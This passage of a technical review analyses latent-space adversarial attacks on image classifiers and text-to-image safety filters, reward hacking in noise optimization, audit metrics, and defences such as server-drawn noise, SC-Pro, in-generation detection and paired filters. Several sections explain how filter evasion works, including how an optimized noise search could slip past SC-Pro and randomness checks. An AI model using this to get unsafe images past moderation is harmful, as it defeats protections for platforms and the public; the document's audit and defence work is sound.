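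Frequency can't explain all of this. The IDATA tests also included two attacks that mainly alter colours, and these lost 47.8 and 39.2 points, even though a colour shift often covers a broad area. The size of the change probably also matters. LTA made larger changes than the pixel-based attacks it was compared with, and larger changes are harder to remove at any frequency. It did best against DiffPure with VGG-16 as the source, where its images differed most from the originals.

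Chen, Chen and colleagues offered a different explanation for DiffAttack's resistance to purification. The attack denoises its images during the search, so whatever remains has already survived a kind of purification. This may be true, but denoising during the search isn't necessary to resist DiffPure, since LTA involves no denoising and did better than DiffAttack in the same test.

Success rates can vary widely between experiments. In TRAIL, DiffAttack succeeded 72.1% of the time against DiffPure, about twice its rate in Shaar and colleagues' tests. Xue, Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 77.4%, but it also changes the diffusion model's weights, so it isn't purely a latent search. One of the weaker colour attacks in TRAIL scored 55.3% against DiffPure but no more than 26.5% against any of nine other defences. DiffPure alone probably damaged many of those images enough to cause errors.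 An error rate for clean images after purification would have settled this, but the paper doesn't give one.

### A pixel attack that survives better

Shaar and colleagues compared LTA with seven other attacks, but not with OPS, the strongest pixel attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OPS, which varies both the image and the source classifier during the search, so the change has to mislead many slightly different versions of the classifier.

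The next table compares attack success rates with ResNet-50 as the source model. The I-FGSM and OPS figures come from the benchmark, and the LTA figures come from Shaar and colleagues. I-FGSM is a basic pixel attack that transfers poorly, so its scores roughly indicate how often each defended classifier is wrong even without an attack.

| Defence | I-FGSM | LTA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarial examples | 39.7% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
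| HGD, a denoiser trained to protect the classifier's features | 5.9% | 91.3% | 98.1% |
| Randomized smoothing, a vote over noisy copies | 26.2% | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 63.9% | 88.9% |

OPS did better than LTA against all four defences while keeping every pixel change within 16 levels. It also did better on the seven undefended classifiers that both teams tested, averaging 96.5% to LTA's 87.6%. The two teams used different samples of photographs, so small gaps mean little. But attacks that appear in both papers scored similarly against these four defences, usually within a point or two, and OPS's 25-point lead over LTA against DiffPure is much larger than that.

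This undermines the idea that latent search is uniquely good at surviving purification. A pixel attack can also find robust changes if it is optimized to work under enough variations. The decoder may provide some of that robustness without extra effort.

LTA scores 57.6% against adversarially trained classifiers, but a weak attack (first column) already scores almost 40% there, so LTA accounts for only part of that success. Against DiffPure and HGD, the weak attack scores below 10%, so most of LTA's success there must come from the attack itself.

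Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing different kinds of attacks, partly because attackers can combine them. They also recommend saving adversarial images in an ordinary format such as PNG before testing, since rounding to whole brightness levels can weaken a change that worked before the image was saved. This matters for safety filters, which usually receive an image file.

### Where the generator does seem to block the search

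DiffAttack provides better evidence of a limit than LTA does. When Chen, Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers whose weights they had, each of the five pixel attacks in their main comparison cut accuracy to 2.7% or less. DiffAttack left accuracy at 3.7% on ResNet-50 and 13.9% on Inception v3. They noted that other attacks based on generative models also fail some of the time, even with full access to the classifier.

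LTA fooled its source classifier every time, so the decoder alone can't explain DiffAttack's remaining failures. DiffAttack also has to pass its changes through several denoising steps and preserve the photograph's structure, and either constraint could be the cause. When Chen, Chen and colleagues reversed more denoising steps, the search had more freedom, but the pictures became visibly distorted. The practical limit therefore depends partly on how much distortion the attacker will accept.

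Both attacks start from real photographs and stay fairly close to them. A search over the initial noise can change the image much more, for example by altering the pose or background, so these tests don't measure everything latent search can do.

### From object classifiers to safety filters

All the success rates so far are for object classifiers with 1,000 labels, and any wrong label counted as a success. An attacker facing a safety filter has to move the image from "unsafe" into one particular category, "safe".

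Making an object classifier give a particular label is much harder than causing any mistake. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS succeeded 91.2% of the time on average when any mistake counted, but 37.7% when the classifier had to give a label chosen in advance. Most other targeted attacks almost never succeeded through DiffPure. A safety filter is probably easier to fool than these targeted results suggest, because "safe" covers a huge variety of images while "basset hound" covers one breed. It may still be harder to fool than the 89.9% suggests.

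The TRAIL experiments included CLIP and LLaVA, which are closer to the models used in modern filters. CLIP is the kind of model behind Stable Diffusion's own filter, and LLaVA is a vision-language model. With ResNet-50 as the source model, TRAIL's images misled CLIP 70.4% of the time, though CLIP was already wrong on 30.6% of the untouched photographs. LLaVA's task was to determine whether an image belonged to its correct category, a two-way decision like a filter's. TRAIL raised LLaVA's error rate from 6.9% to 25.1%, while DiffAttack, which doesn't change the diffusion model's weights, raised it only to 15.6%.

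Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, applied latent search to deepfake detectors, which make a two-way decision as NSFW filters do. Their method came first among 13 teams in a competition. They reported transfer for only one pair of detectors. Their attack succeeded there on every image, while pixel attacks that preserved the image's structure about equally well seldom succeeded.

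This suggests that latent search can work against binary classifiers, but deepfake detectors, unlike safety filters, often rely on faint traces left by an image generator. Passing an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder may disturb those traces even without a search, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. The autoencoder would be less likely to change the output of a filter that responds to what the picture shows.

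*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that an NSFW detector from LAION lacked robustness. Blocking images flagged by either this detector or a more robust CLIP-based one maintained or improved accuracy on unsafe images, but blocked more safe ones. Alecci and colleagues tested commercial moderation services with ordinary image changes. Neither study reports a success rate for latent search, and Pan and colleagues gave none for their AdjointDPM examples against Stable Diffusion's filter.

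A version of Shaar and colleagues' test for safety filters would first have to exclude images that the filter misses even when they are unaltered. Alecci and colleagues did this by attacking only images that each service initially judged unsafe. This was necessary because, in one of their test sets, the three services let through between 1.5% and 8.8% of the 1,000 images before any change.

The test would also need two controls for the autoencoder. One would encode and decode each image without a search, and the other would add a random latent change as large as the one the search found. If many images passed the filter after either treatment, less of the evasion could be attributed to the search. People who didn't know the filter's decisions would have to confirm that the images that passed still showed content the filter should block.

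To measure transfer, the researchers would search with one filter and test the resulting images on other types, including a vision-language model. They would also have to report how often each filter blocks harmless pictures, because a filter that blocks nearly everything is hard to fool but useless in practice. The comparison should include a pixel attack as strong as OPS, and all the attacks should produce changes of similar size or visibility.

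Much of this could be done without explicit images. A classifier that only decides whether a picture contains a dog makes the same kind of two-way choice as a safety filter. Running LTA against several such classifiers would show how much its success depends on attacking classifiers with 1,000 labels. The tests could also cover the denoising steps, which LTA leaves out, by starting from generated pictures of dogs and searching over their initial noise. Tests on actual NSFW filters would still be necessary, because those filters learn from different images and may rely on other features, but these tests could then be smaller and controlled by the filters' operators.

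## Does the image keep its content when the filter score falls?

A search can lower a classifier's score in three ways: by finding an image that still shows the content but that the classifier misclassifies, by finding one that no longer shows the content, or by degrading the image until nobody can tell what it shows. Only the first is a successful evasion, but an attack success rate counts all three because it depends only on the classifier's output.

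Even a perfect classifier can have a high attack success rate. Suppose a filter blocks every picture of a dog and nothing else. A search that starts from a picture of a beagle in a garden may end at a picture of the garden alone. The filter correctly lets this picture through, but the attempt still counts as a success.

An adversarial example has to keep its true content, so the garden picture isn't one. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the classifier labelled the original image correctly and that the altered image looks about as unmodified as a real photograph. An attacker facing a safety filter often doesn't need the image to look unmodified.

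In one study, 346 people rated images from six attacks, three of them based on diffusion models, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Images from all six attacks failed to pass as unmodified. Adversarial Content Attack, which searches near the noise of an existing photograph, averaged −1.16, compared with 0.72 for real photographs. Its images only vaguely resembled the originals and usually showed the main object in an abstract style. The target was a classifier trained to resist pixel attacks, which may have forced larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. The raters judged only whether an image looked modified, so the study didn't measure how often the content was lost.

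### Reward hacking

People who use noise optimization to improve pictures have the same problem. They score each picture with a reward model, such as a network trained to predict how attractive people will find it, and look for pictures with higher scores. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the pictures get worse by the standard it was meant to measure. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as rising scores on images that people judge to be lower in quality.

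He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formal version. Let $\tilde R$ be the score that a developer optimizes, $R$ the true quality, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average of $R$ over the images from a model $\pi$. The score is hackable, relative to a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

A model can get the best possible score and still be worse than the one the developer started with. In one example, the score measured how well software could read the text on a shop sign. Training the model to raise that score produced noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds.

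*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic, artifact-heavy images across a wide range of rewards. That work changed the model's weights, but a search over noise can go wrong in the same way. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), Ma, Tong and colleagues generated images from many random noise arrays and kept the ones that a classifier scored highest for the intended class. As the search grew, the images improved on one standard quality measure but became much less varied. This search used no gradients, so trying many seeds could cause the same problem.

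Unlike someone improving pictures, an attacker wants the classifier to be wrong. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the search finds a shortcut in the reward model, and the images still look like the generator's ordinary output. In the second, the images no longer resemble that output. Against a filter, the first kind could be a real evasion if the content is still there, while the second is more likely to ruin the image.

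### Direct Noise Optimization and improbable noise

Tang and colleagues' method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the noise to raise the reward of a single image:

$$\max_z\; r(M_\theta(z))$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the complete generation process and $r$ is the reward. With a stochastic sampler, $z$ includes the initial noise and the fresh noise added at each step. Tang and colleagues found that adjusting all of this noise raised the reward faster than adjusting the initial noise alone.

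DNO was tested with rewards that conflicted with the prompt. In one case, the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was the image's average brightness. After 50 optimization steps, the reward had risen as intended, but the duck was white, so the image no longer matched the prompt.

They traced much of the problem to improbable noise. A diffusion model learns from random Gaussian noise, so it may make large errors on an array that random sampling would almost never produce. An array of thousands of zeros is an extreme example, even though each zero is an ordinary value for Gaussian noise.

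DNO's penalty measures how improbable an array is. It cuts the array into $m$ short pieces $z_i$ of $k$ values each, usually two, and averages the pieces. For random noise the average should be close to zero, and the chance that its length exceeds $M$ is at most

$$2e^{-mM^2/(2k)}$$

A second check tests whether the values in each piece vary independently and by the right amount. The method repeats both checks after shuffling the array, to catch patterns that a single division into pieces would miss. It then adds the logarithms of the two probability bounds to the reward, so less probable noise is favored only if it raises the rest of the reward enough to offset the lower bounds.

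Small changes to the initial noise can make it very improbable if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a search raises every value in Stable Diffusion 1.5's initial noise by 0.1. If the values are grouped into 8,192 pairs, the average pair now has a length of about 0.14. The probability of random noise having an average at least that long is at most 3 in a billion billion. The length of the whole array only rises from about 128 to 128.6, which is within normal variation.

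A check on length alone would therefore miss this change. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, point out that several earlier penalties checked little besides length. Using images made from the prompt "A car", they show that noise with the right mix of values can still contain patterns that spoil the picture. Their penalty also checks the frequencies in the noise. In their tests on a one-step generator, it prevented reward hacking and gave higher scores than earlier penalties.

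In Tang and colleagues' brightness and darkness tests, the penalty slowed the search slightly but kept the images closer to their prompts. When images had almost the same reward, those made without the penalty were more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour. The penalty helped less with rewards trained on human preferences.

But a noise penalty can't guarantee that the image keeps its content. Generators don't always follow their prompts, so ordinary noise sometimes produces a picture without the requested object. If a search finds such noise, the penalty stays low. The penalty should therefore be better at preventing ruined images than missing content.

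### Close in noise, far apart in the image

In *MIRA* (October 2025), Zhai, Singh and colleagues showed that DNO could lose an image's content even with its penalty on. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "an image of a fly" and used DNO to raise the picture's Aesthetic Score, a prediction of how attractive people would find it. The result scored highly but showed no fly. When they rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost completely black pictures that left out details such as a white cat. When they rewarded small file size, a picture of a blue pig became nearly blank.

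Zhai and colleagues argued that keeping the new noise close to the old noise doesn't ensure that the images stay close. They showed pairs of clearly different images made from almost identical noise and the same prompt. They also gave a proof for a much simpler process than a diffusion model, in which each step multiplies the current value by a constant $\theta$ and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$:

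$$x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t$$

Suppose the process runs for $T$ steps from two starting values, $z_1$ and $z_2$. KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, is then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

After many steps with $\sigma = 1$, the factor in front of the squared distance is about 0.105 for $\theta = 1.1$ and 49.5 for $\theta = 10$. The same distance between starting values therefore gives a divergence about 470 times as large when $\theta = 10$.

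The proof rules out only a single limit on noise that works for every model, which is a weaker result than the claim may suggest. For any fixed $\theta$, halving the distance between the starting values cuts the divergence to a quarter, so closer starting values still give closer results within any one process of this kind.

Other research on real diffusion models is compatible with both views. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) looked at images from flat slices of the noise space and suggested that when two noise arrays are close, their images differ by at most some constant times the difference in noise. *Smooth Diffusion* (2023) argued that ordinary diffusion models don't guarantee smooth changes and proposed training them to keep the ratio of image change to noise change constant. Both papers can be right if the constant in the first exists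 but is large, so an auditor who doesn't know its value has to compare the images directly.

### A penalty on the image

MIRA adds a penalty for moving away from the images that the original noise would have produced. Ideally, the search would maximize

$$r(x_0) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(x_0 \mid z)\;\|\;p(x_0 \mid z_0)\,\big]$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ is the new noise and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can calculate this divergence directly for real images, so MIRA uses a substitute. At each denoising step, the model estimates a direction that would make the noisy array more probable. MIRA squares the length of this estimate, weights it by the noise level and adds up the results over all steps. The penalty grows as the total for the new image falls below the total for the original.

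This substitute compares only lengths, so two very different pictures could have the same total and receive no penalty. Zhai and colleagues left the question of how closely it tracks the true divergence to future work. They supported the substitute with a separate measure of distance from Stable Diffusion 1.5's ordinary output, which was 0.063 for MIRA's images and 0.281 for DNO's.

One hundred volunteers also compared pictures of animals that the two methods had optimized for Aesthetic Score. They chose the picture they would rather receive, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against looks, and a tie counted as half a win. MIRA won 80.30% of the comparisons. In a separate study with a newer model, SDXL, and a different reward, it won only 55.75%. These figures measure preference, not how many pictures showed the right animal.

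The penalty also limited how far the reward could rise. The table gives average rewards for the animal prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator.

| Reward | No optimization | DNO | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.37 | 9.04 | 5.65 |
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Darkness | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

MIRA kept more than 80% of DNO's gain in brightness and darkness but only about 8% of its gain in Aesthetic Score. Generating 50 ordinary images and keeping the best one gave a higher Aesthetic Score, 6.11, in about a third of the time. MIRA's pictures may have kept their animals partly because the search changed the pictures so little.

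A fairer comparison would hold the reward equal, for example by stopping DNO once it reached 5.65. Zhai and colleagues noted that stopping early would keep images closer to the prompt but give a lower reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared models trained with and without a KL penalty at similar rewards and found similar faults in their images, which suggested that the penalty mainly delayed reward hacking. MIRA's penalty works differently and doesn't change the model, so it may not have the same weakness.

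### What the noise limit in the ImageNet audit allowed

These results make the AdjointDPM audit of an ImageNet classifier harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues let each noise value change by at most 0.8 so that the images would "not visually change too much", but this limit is not small relative to the noise's standard deviation of 1.

An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values, and a typical noise array of that size has a length of about 222. If the search moved every value by the full 0.8, the new array would be about 177 away from the old one, which is more than half the distance of about 314 between two unrelated arrays. The actual changes may have been much smaller, but the paper doesn't report their size.

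The limit also allows improbable noise. If every value moved by 0.8 in a direction unrelated to its starting value, the length of the array would grow from 222 to about 284. Random arrays of this size almost never differ from the typical length by more than 3. DNO penalizes improbable noise, but the paper describes no such penalty.

Pan and colleagues showed pairs of images for readers to compare by eye but did not measure their similarity. Some searches may also have produced the target class by changing the image to actually show it, just as the same method made dogs look more like a chosen breed. The 51.2% misclassification rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of attempts that fooled the classifier and kept the content. That share would be 46% if raters had confirmed the original class in 90% of the misclassified images, and 20% if they had confirmed it in 40%.

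### The valid success rate

The valid success rate is the share of all attempts in which the classifier gives the wrong answer and people still see the original content:

$$\text{valid success rate} = \frac{\text{images that fool the classifier and keep their content}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Suppose an auditor starts with 100 generated dog pictures whose breed the classifier and the raters both identify correctly. The auditor runs a search on each picture and shows the results to the raters again.

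| Result of the search | Pictures |
|---|---|
| The classifier still names the original breed | 40 |
| The classifier is fooled, and raters see the original breed | 25 |
| The classifier names another breed, and raters no longer see the original one | 20 |
| The classifier names another breed, and raters see no recognizable dog | 15 |

The classifier's answer changed in 60 of the 100 attempts, so the attack success rate is 60%. The valid success rate is 25%. In the third row the classifier may well be right, and in the fourth no breed would be correct. With only 100 attempts, the 25% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 34%.

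An audit therefore has to record the classifier's and the raters' labels for every picture, before and after the search. Pan and colleagues do not make clear whether their 830 samples include pictures the classifier had misclassified before the search.

The audit also needs a control with random noise changes of the same size. If these produced 5 valid successes out of 100, only about 20 of the 25 points could be attributed to the search. Reporting the distance in noise would help others repeat the test, but it can't replace the raters' judgement.

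Raters should name the breed they see. Asking whether the picture looks modified, as in the Latent Transfer Attack user study, doesn't test whether the content survived, because a picture can look edited and still clearly show a beagle. The auditor also has to screen the raters. Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people and got 346 usable sets of ratings, after excluding many of the others through tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention.

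Automatic measures are cheaper than human ratings but can mislead. In the SCOOTER tests, the attack Natural Color Fool ranked best overall on a set of standard image-quality measures, but people rated its images as the most obviously modified. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, could rate all the images from one attack for less than $5, compared with about £215 for a human study. It detected most of the altered images from four of the attacks, but only 61% of those from Adversarial Content Attack and 29% of those from another diffusion-based attack. GPT-4o might do better at naming what a picture shows, but SCOOTER didn't test this.

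Tang et al. and Zhai et al. both used CLIP to measure how well images matched their prompts. That would be risky in an audit of Stable Diffusion's own filter, which also uses CLIP. An image that misled the filter might mislead the content check too, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the content was gone.

Comparing scores from several filters could help an auditor decide which pictures to show raters first. He et al. compare an image's rank on the score being optimized with its average rank on other scores. An auditor could do the same with safety scores from different filters. If a picture scores as safer than 95% of a batch on one filter but safer than only 30% and 40% on two others, the difference is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. A gap this large suggests that the first filter's score is wrong and the content is still there. A small gap could mean that the content is gone or that all three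 scores are wrong in the same way, so raters would still need to see a sample of those pictures.

People will disagree more about unsafe content than about dog breeds. The three annotators who labelled images for UnsafeBench agreed only moderately. An auditor should therefore give raters the filter's written policy, have several of them judge each picture and report the cases they couldn't settle. If the raters were split on 5 of the 25 dog pictures, the auditor should report a valid success rate of 20% to 25%.

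## Can a defender detect or disrupt latent search?

A company that runs its own generator can prevent attackers from controlling the initial noise, or check the image while the model is still generating it. A platform that receives finished images can do neither and has to rely on its filter. Researchers have mostly tested defences on deceptive prompts and small pixel changes, so much of the evidence about latent search is indirect.

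### Drawing the noise on the server

The simplest defence is for the server to draw the initial noise itself and refuse latents and noise arrays from outside. A customer then can't submit an array found by a search, or make small changes to one that worked. This stops latent search on hosted services that accept latents, but customers of other services can still sample repeatedly. *SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) treats server-drawn noise as the normal situation and assumes that users can't influence how a service draws it.

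If a service accepts seeds and its generator is public, someone could still try many seeds on their own computer against a public filter and submit only one that worked. The service can prevent this by combining each seed with a secret number before generating the noise. The same seed still reproduces the same picture on that service, but customers can't predict the picture beforehand. They have to make every attempt on the service, where the operator can count blocked images and suspend accounts.

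A service that has to accept noise from customers can check whether it looks random. The checks that Tang and colleagues built into Direct Noise Optimization would flag a noise array in which every value had moved by 0.1 in the same direction. But they designed those checks as a penalty within a search. An attacker can use them the same way to find noise that looks random, so they would catch only attackers who don't account for them.

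Drawing the initial noise on the server doesn't protect against an intruder who has replaced the function that draws it, as in DiffusionHijack. It also can't help a social network that checks uploads, because the uploader chose the noise on their own computer and the network receives only pixels.

### SC-Pro and nearby images

A deceptive prompt that gets one image past the filter often fails when the noise or the prompt's embedding changes slightly. Before releasing an image, SC-Pro therefore generates 15 more from nearby inputs and runs the filter on all 16. It releases the original only if the share judged safe is above a threshold.

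In the version called spherical probing, each nearby input lies at the same distance from the original, in a random direction. If $z$ is the original input, $d$ the number of values in it and $n_i$ a random Gaussian array, the nearby input is

$$z_i = z + \eta\sqrt{d}\,\frac{n_i}{\|n_i\|}$$

Park and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.15 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Larger changes caused the filter to block many more ordinary images.

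The table shows the share of images that passed Stable Diffusion's own filter, alone and with SC-Pro. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion write deceptive prompts automatically, and I2P is a collection of prompts written by people. SC-Pro can vary either the prompt's embedding or the initial noise. The last column uses a faster model that generates each extra image in one step.

| Prompts | Filter alone | Varying the prompt | Varying the noise | One-step model |
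|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 88.7% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 67.3% | 18.7% | 30.5% | 32.5% |
| I2P | 48.7% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 54.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.3% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

SC-Pro stopped most of the deceptive prompts that had worked against the filter alone, but it raised the share of ordinary images blocked from 1.3% to 11.3%. With a different filter, MHSC, SC-Pro blocked 2.5% of ordinary images, but 38.7% of SneakyPrompt's images passed. The gains were also smaller on a newer model, SDXL, where SC-Pro with the built-in filter reduced SneakyPrompt's pass rate from 69.0% to 45.5%.

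These rates count images that passed, whether or not they were unsafe. Park and colleagues noted that some were too poor in quality to judge, so the filter may have been right to pass some of them.

The full method took 65.27 seconds on a V100 GPU, and the one-step version took 2.48 seconds. However, the one-step version let through more I2P images than the filter did alone. A company that chose the faster version could therefore end up with weaker protection against prompts written by people.

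Park and colleagues tested SC-Pro on deceptive prompts and altered input images, but not on optimized noise. A simplified calculation suggests a search could evade it. The calculation assumes that the boundary between blocked and passed noise is flat near the array the search found. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, varying the noise moves the array by 0.15 × 128 = 19.2, but almost all of this movement is parallel to the boundary. The movement towards or away from the boundary is typically only about 0.15.

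If the search stopped 0.15 past the boundary, each extra image would have about a 16% chance of being blocked, so we would expect two or three blocks out of 15. If it continued to 0.45 past the boundary, the chance would fall to about 0.1%, and SC-Pro would probably fail to detect the search. Even 0.45 is only 0.35% of the length of a typical noise array. Real boundaries are curved, which could make the extra images more informative, so someone would have to measure how well SC-Pro works against noise optimization.

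Social networks can't use SC-Pro, because they have neither the prompt nor the initial noise. They could add random noise to the uploaded image and run the filter on several noisy copies. Park and colleagues tried this against SneakyPrompt, and 37.0% of the images passed, about twice as many as with the full SC-Pro method. Changing an image's pixels doesn't vary its content the way regenerating it does.

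### Checking the image while the model makes it

In-generation detection (IGD) tries to recognize an unsafe image before the model has finished it. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a small classifier to the noise that the denoising network predicts at step 5 of 50. This prediction contains information about the final image because the prompt influences it. If the classifier labels the prediction unsafe, generation stops.

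The classifier was trained on 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its accuracy averaged 93.77% on a set made up mostly of adversarial prompts. At a threshold that detected 95% of the unsafe prompts, it also flagged 7.15% of the safe ones. In tests with plain unsafe prompts, the false positive rate at 95% detection averaged 19.43% over seven categories and was 26.12% with the categories combined.

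Adversarial prompts were easier to detect than plain ones, but this difference may come from the samples. Both tests included unaltered sexual prompts from I2P, and the false positive rate for those was 26% in one test and 6% in the other.

Even the lower rate would cause many wrong decisions on a service where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are unsafe. IGD would catch 95 of them and stop about 708 harmless ones, so 88% of the requests it stopped would be harmless. IGD would work better for triggering a slower, more accurate check than for refusing requests.

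The classifier may also have learned to detect picture style rather than safety. All the unsafe prompts in the main tests came from I2P, a dataset of prompts written for image generators, and all the safe ones were photo captions. These two sources may lead to different styles of picture. Testing the classifier on harmless prompts written like those in I2P would check for this.

The tests varied only the prompt, so they didn't measure how IGD performs against latent search. IGD might work against a search over the initial noise, because such a search usually keeps the prompt, and the prompt should still influence the prediction. But it might also fail, because at step 5 the array is still mostly noise, and a good prediction of that noise closely resembles the array the attacker chose. The attacker therefore controls much of what the classifier receives. IGD also can't detect changes to the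 final latent, because they happen long after its check.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) detects NSFW content using features from inside the denoising network during the early steps. It relies on the finding that changing the prompt in later steps leaves most of the image's main characteristics intact. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small network to predict a safety score from the model's current estimate of the clean latent. That network learned from the scores of existing image filters, so as a detector it would probably repeat some of their mistakes.

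Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, convert each partly denoised latent into a rough picture and classify that. The VAE decoder is too slow to run repeatedly, so they approximate it with a linear formula:

$$\hat{x}_t = Wz_t + b$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to examples of the real decoder's output. One hundred examples were enough to produce recognizable pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. The formula reduced conversion time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak memory use by more than 97%. Across nine diffusion models, FlowGuard's F1 score was more than 30% higher than earlier methods' scores.

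FlowGuard also removes high frequencies from the rough picture before classifying it, because most of the fine detail at that stage is noise. This should make FlowGuard hard to mislead with fine texture. But the changes in Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) were mostly broad and smooth, so removing high frequencies would leave most of them in place.

Yang, Fan and colleagues argue that a rough picture is good enough because the classifier's output can't differ much between similar pictures. If $f$ is the classifier, $D$ the real decoder and $D_{\text{lin}}$ the approximation, then

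$$\|f(D_{\text{lin}}(z)) - f(D(z))\| \le L\,\|D_{\text{lin}}(z) - D(z)\|$$

where $L$ is the largest rate at which the classifier's output can change. This is true, but adversarial examples exist because $L$ can be very large, so the limit offers little reassurance when someone is deliberately looking for differences. The approximation could still help a defender, because an image that misleads the output filter through some detail of the real decoder may look quite different after the linear formula.

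### How often filters disagree without an attack

Filters also make many mistakes on images that nobody has tried to disguise. In a March 2026 comparison, Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then checked three filters against the labels. Stable Diffusion's own filter agreed with the labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the earlier Unsafe Diffusion project on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

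The agreement rate doesn't separate missed unsafe images from wrongly blocked safe ones. But if many of the errors were misses, an attacker could get past the weaker filters by trying a few seeds, without latent search.

The same project shows that one filter can miss many images that another flags. On one set of unsafe prompts, the Moderation API flagged 28.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. After a different filter, NSFW-detector, had removed the images it considered unsafe, the Moderation API still flagged 19.0% of the original total, so NSFW-detector had caught only about a third of the images the API flagged. The prompts also asked for violent, hateful and political images, which NSFW-detector may not have been designed to find.

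### Adding a second filter

If a service blocks every image that either of two filters flags, an attacker has to fool both. The second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, a service that uses a CLIP-based filter could add a vision-language model. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 4 billion parameters, trained partly on generated images designed to be difficult to classify.

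Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues measured the benefit of a second filter in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They tested the NSFW detector that LAION used to clean its image dataset, along with two simpler detectors based on CLIP, which give an image the label of the most similar example in a labelled set. "Robust CLIP" is a version of CLIP trained to resist pixel attacks. The attack in the last column changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The attacker knew the model that produced the embeddings but not how the detector used them.

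| Detector | Safe images accepted | Unsafe images caught | Unsafe images caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION's detector and robust CLIP | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The pair missed 9.0% of the attacked images. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, they would together miss about 12% (71.8% × 17.2%), so combining them helped at least as much as independence would predict. Most of the benefit came from robust CLIP, which caught 82.8% on its own.

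However, the pair wrongly blocked 10.4% of ordinary safe images, while LAION's detector alone blocked 1.8%. When the attack tried to make safe images look unsafe, the pair accepted only 9.3% of them. Someone could use this weakness to get another person's harmless pictures removed, though few people would want their own blocked.

A second filter may help less against latent search than against pixel attacks. LTA attacks built using ResNet-50 succeeded about 89% of the time against other object classifiers, and their lead over the strongest pixel attacks came from classifiers whose design differs from ResNet-50's. If safety filters behave the same way, images found by searching against one filter would often get past the second too. But nobody has reported how well latent search transfers between safety filters.

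### Training filters on attacked images

Robust CLIP comes from adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered. Croce and colleagues used a version that needs no labels. Let $\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)$ be the original model's embedding of an image $x$, and let $\phi$ be the model in training. For each image, the method finds the small pixel change $\delta$ that moves the embedding most, then adjusts the model to reduce that movement:

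$$\min_\phi \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Robust CLIP was trained on changes of up to $\epsilon = 4$ brightness levels, but it also resisted changes of up to 8 levels in the NSFW test. Latent search may exceed both limits. LTA typically changed pixel values by about 20 levels or more, and a search over the initial noise can produce a completely different picture.

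Object classifiers provide a more direct test. Shaar and colleagues ran LTA against five defences, and adversarially trained classifiers were the most resistant with every source model. LTA's success rate against them was 57.6% with ResNet-50 as the source, 58.3% with ResNet-152 and 74.4% with VGG-16. These rates are roughly 16 to 33 percentage points higher than the weakest pixel attack's in each comparison.

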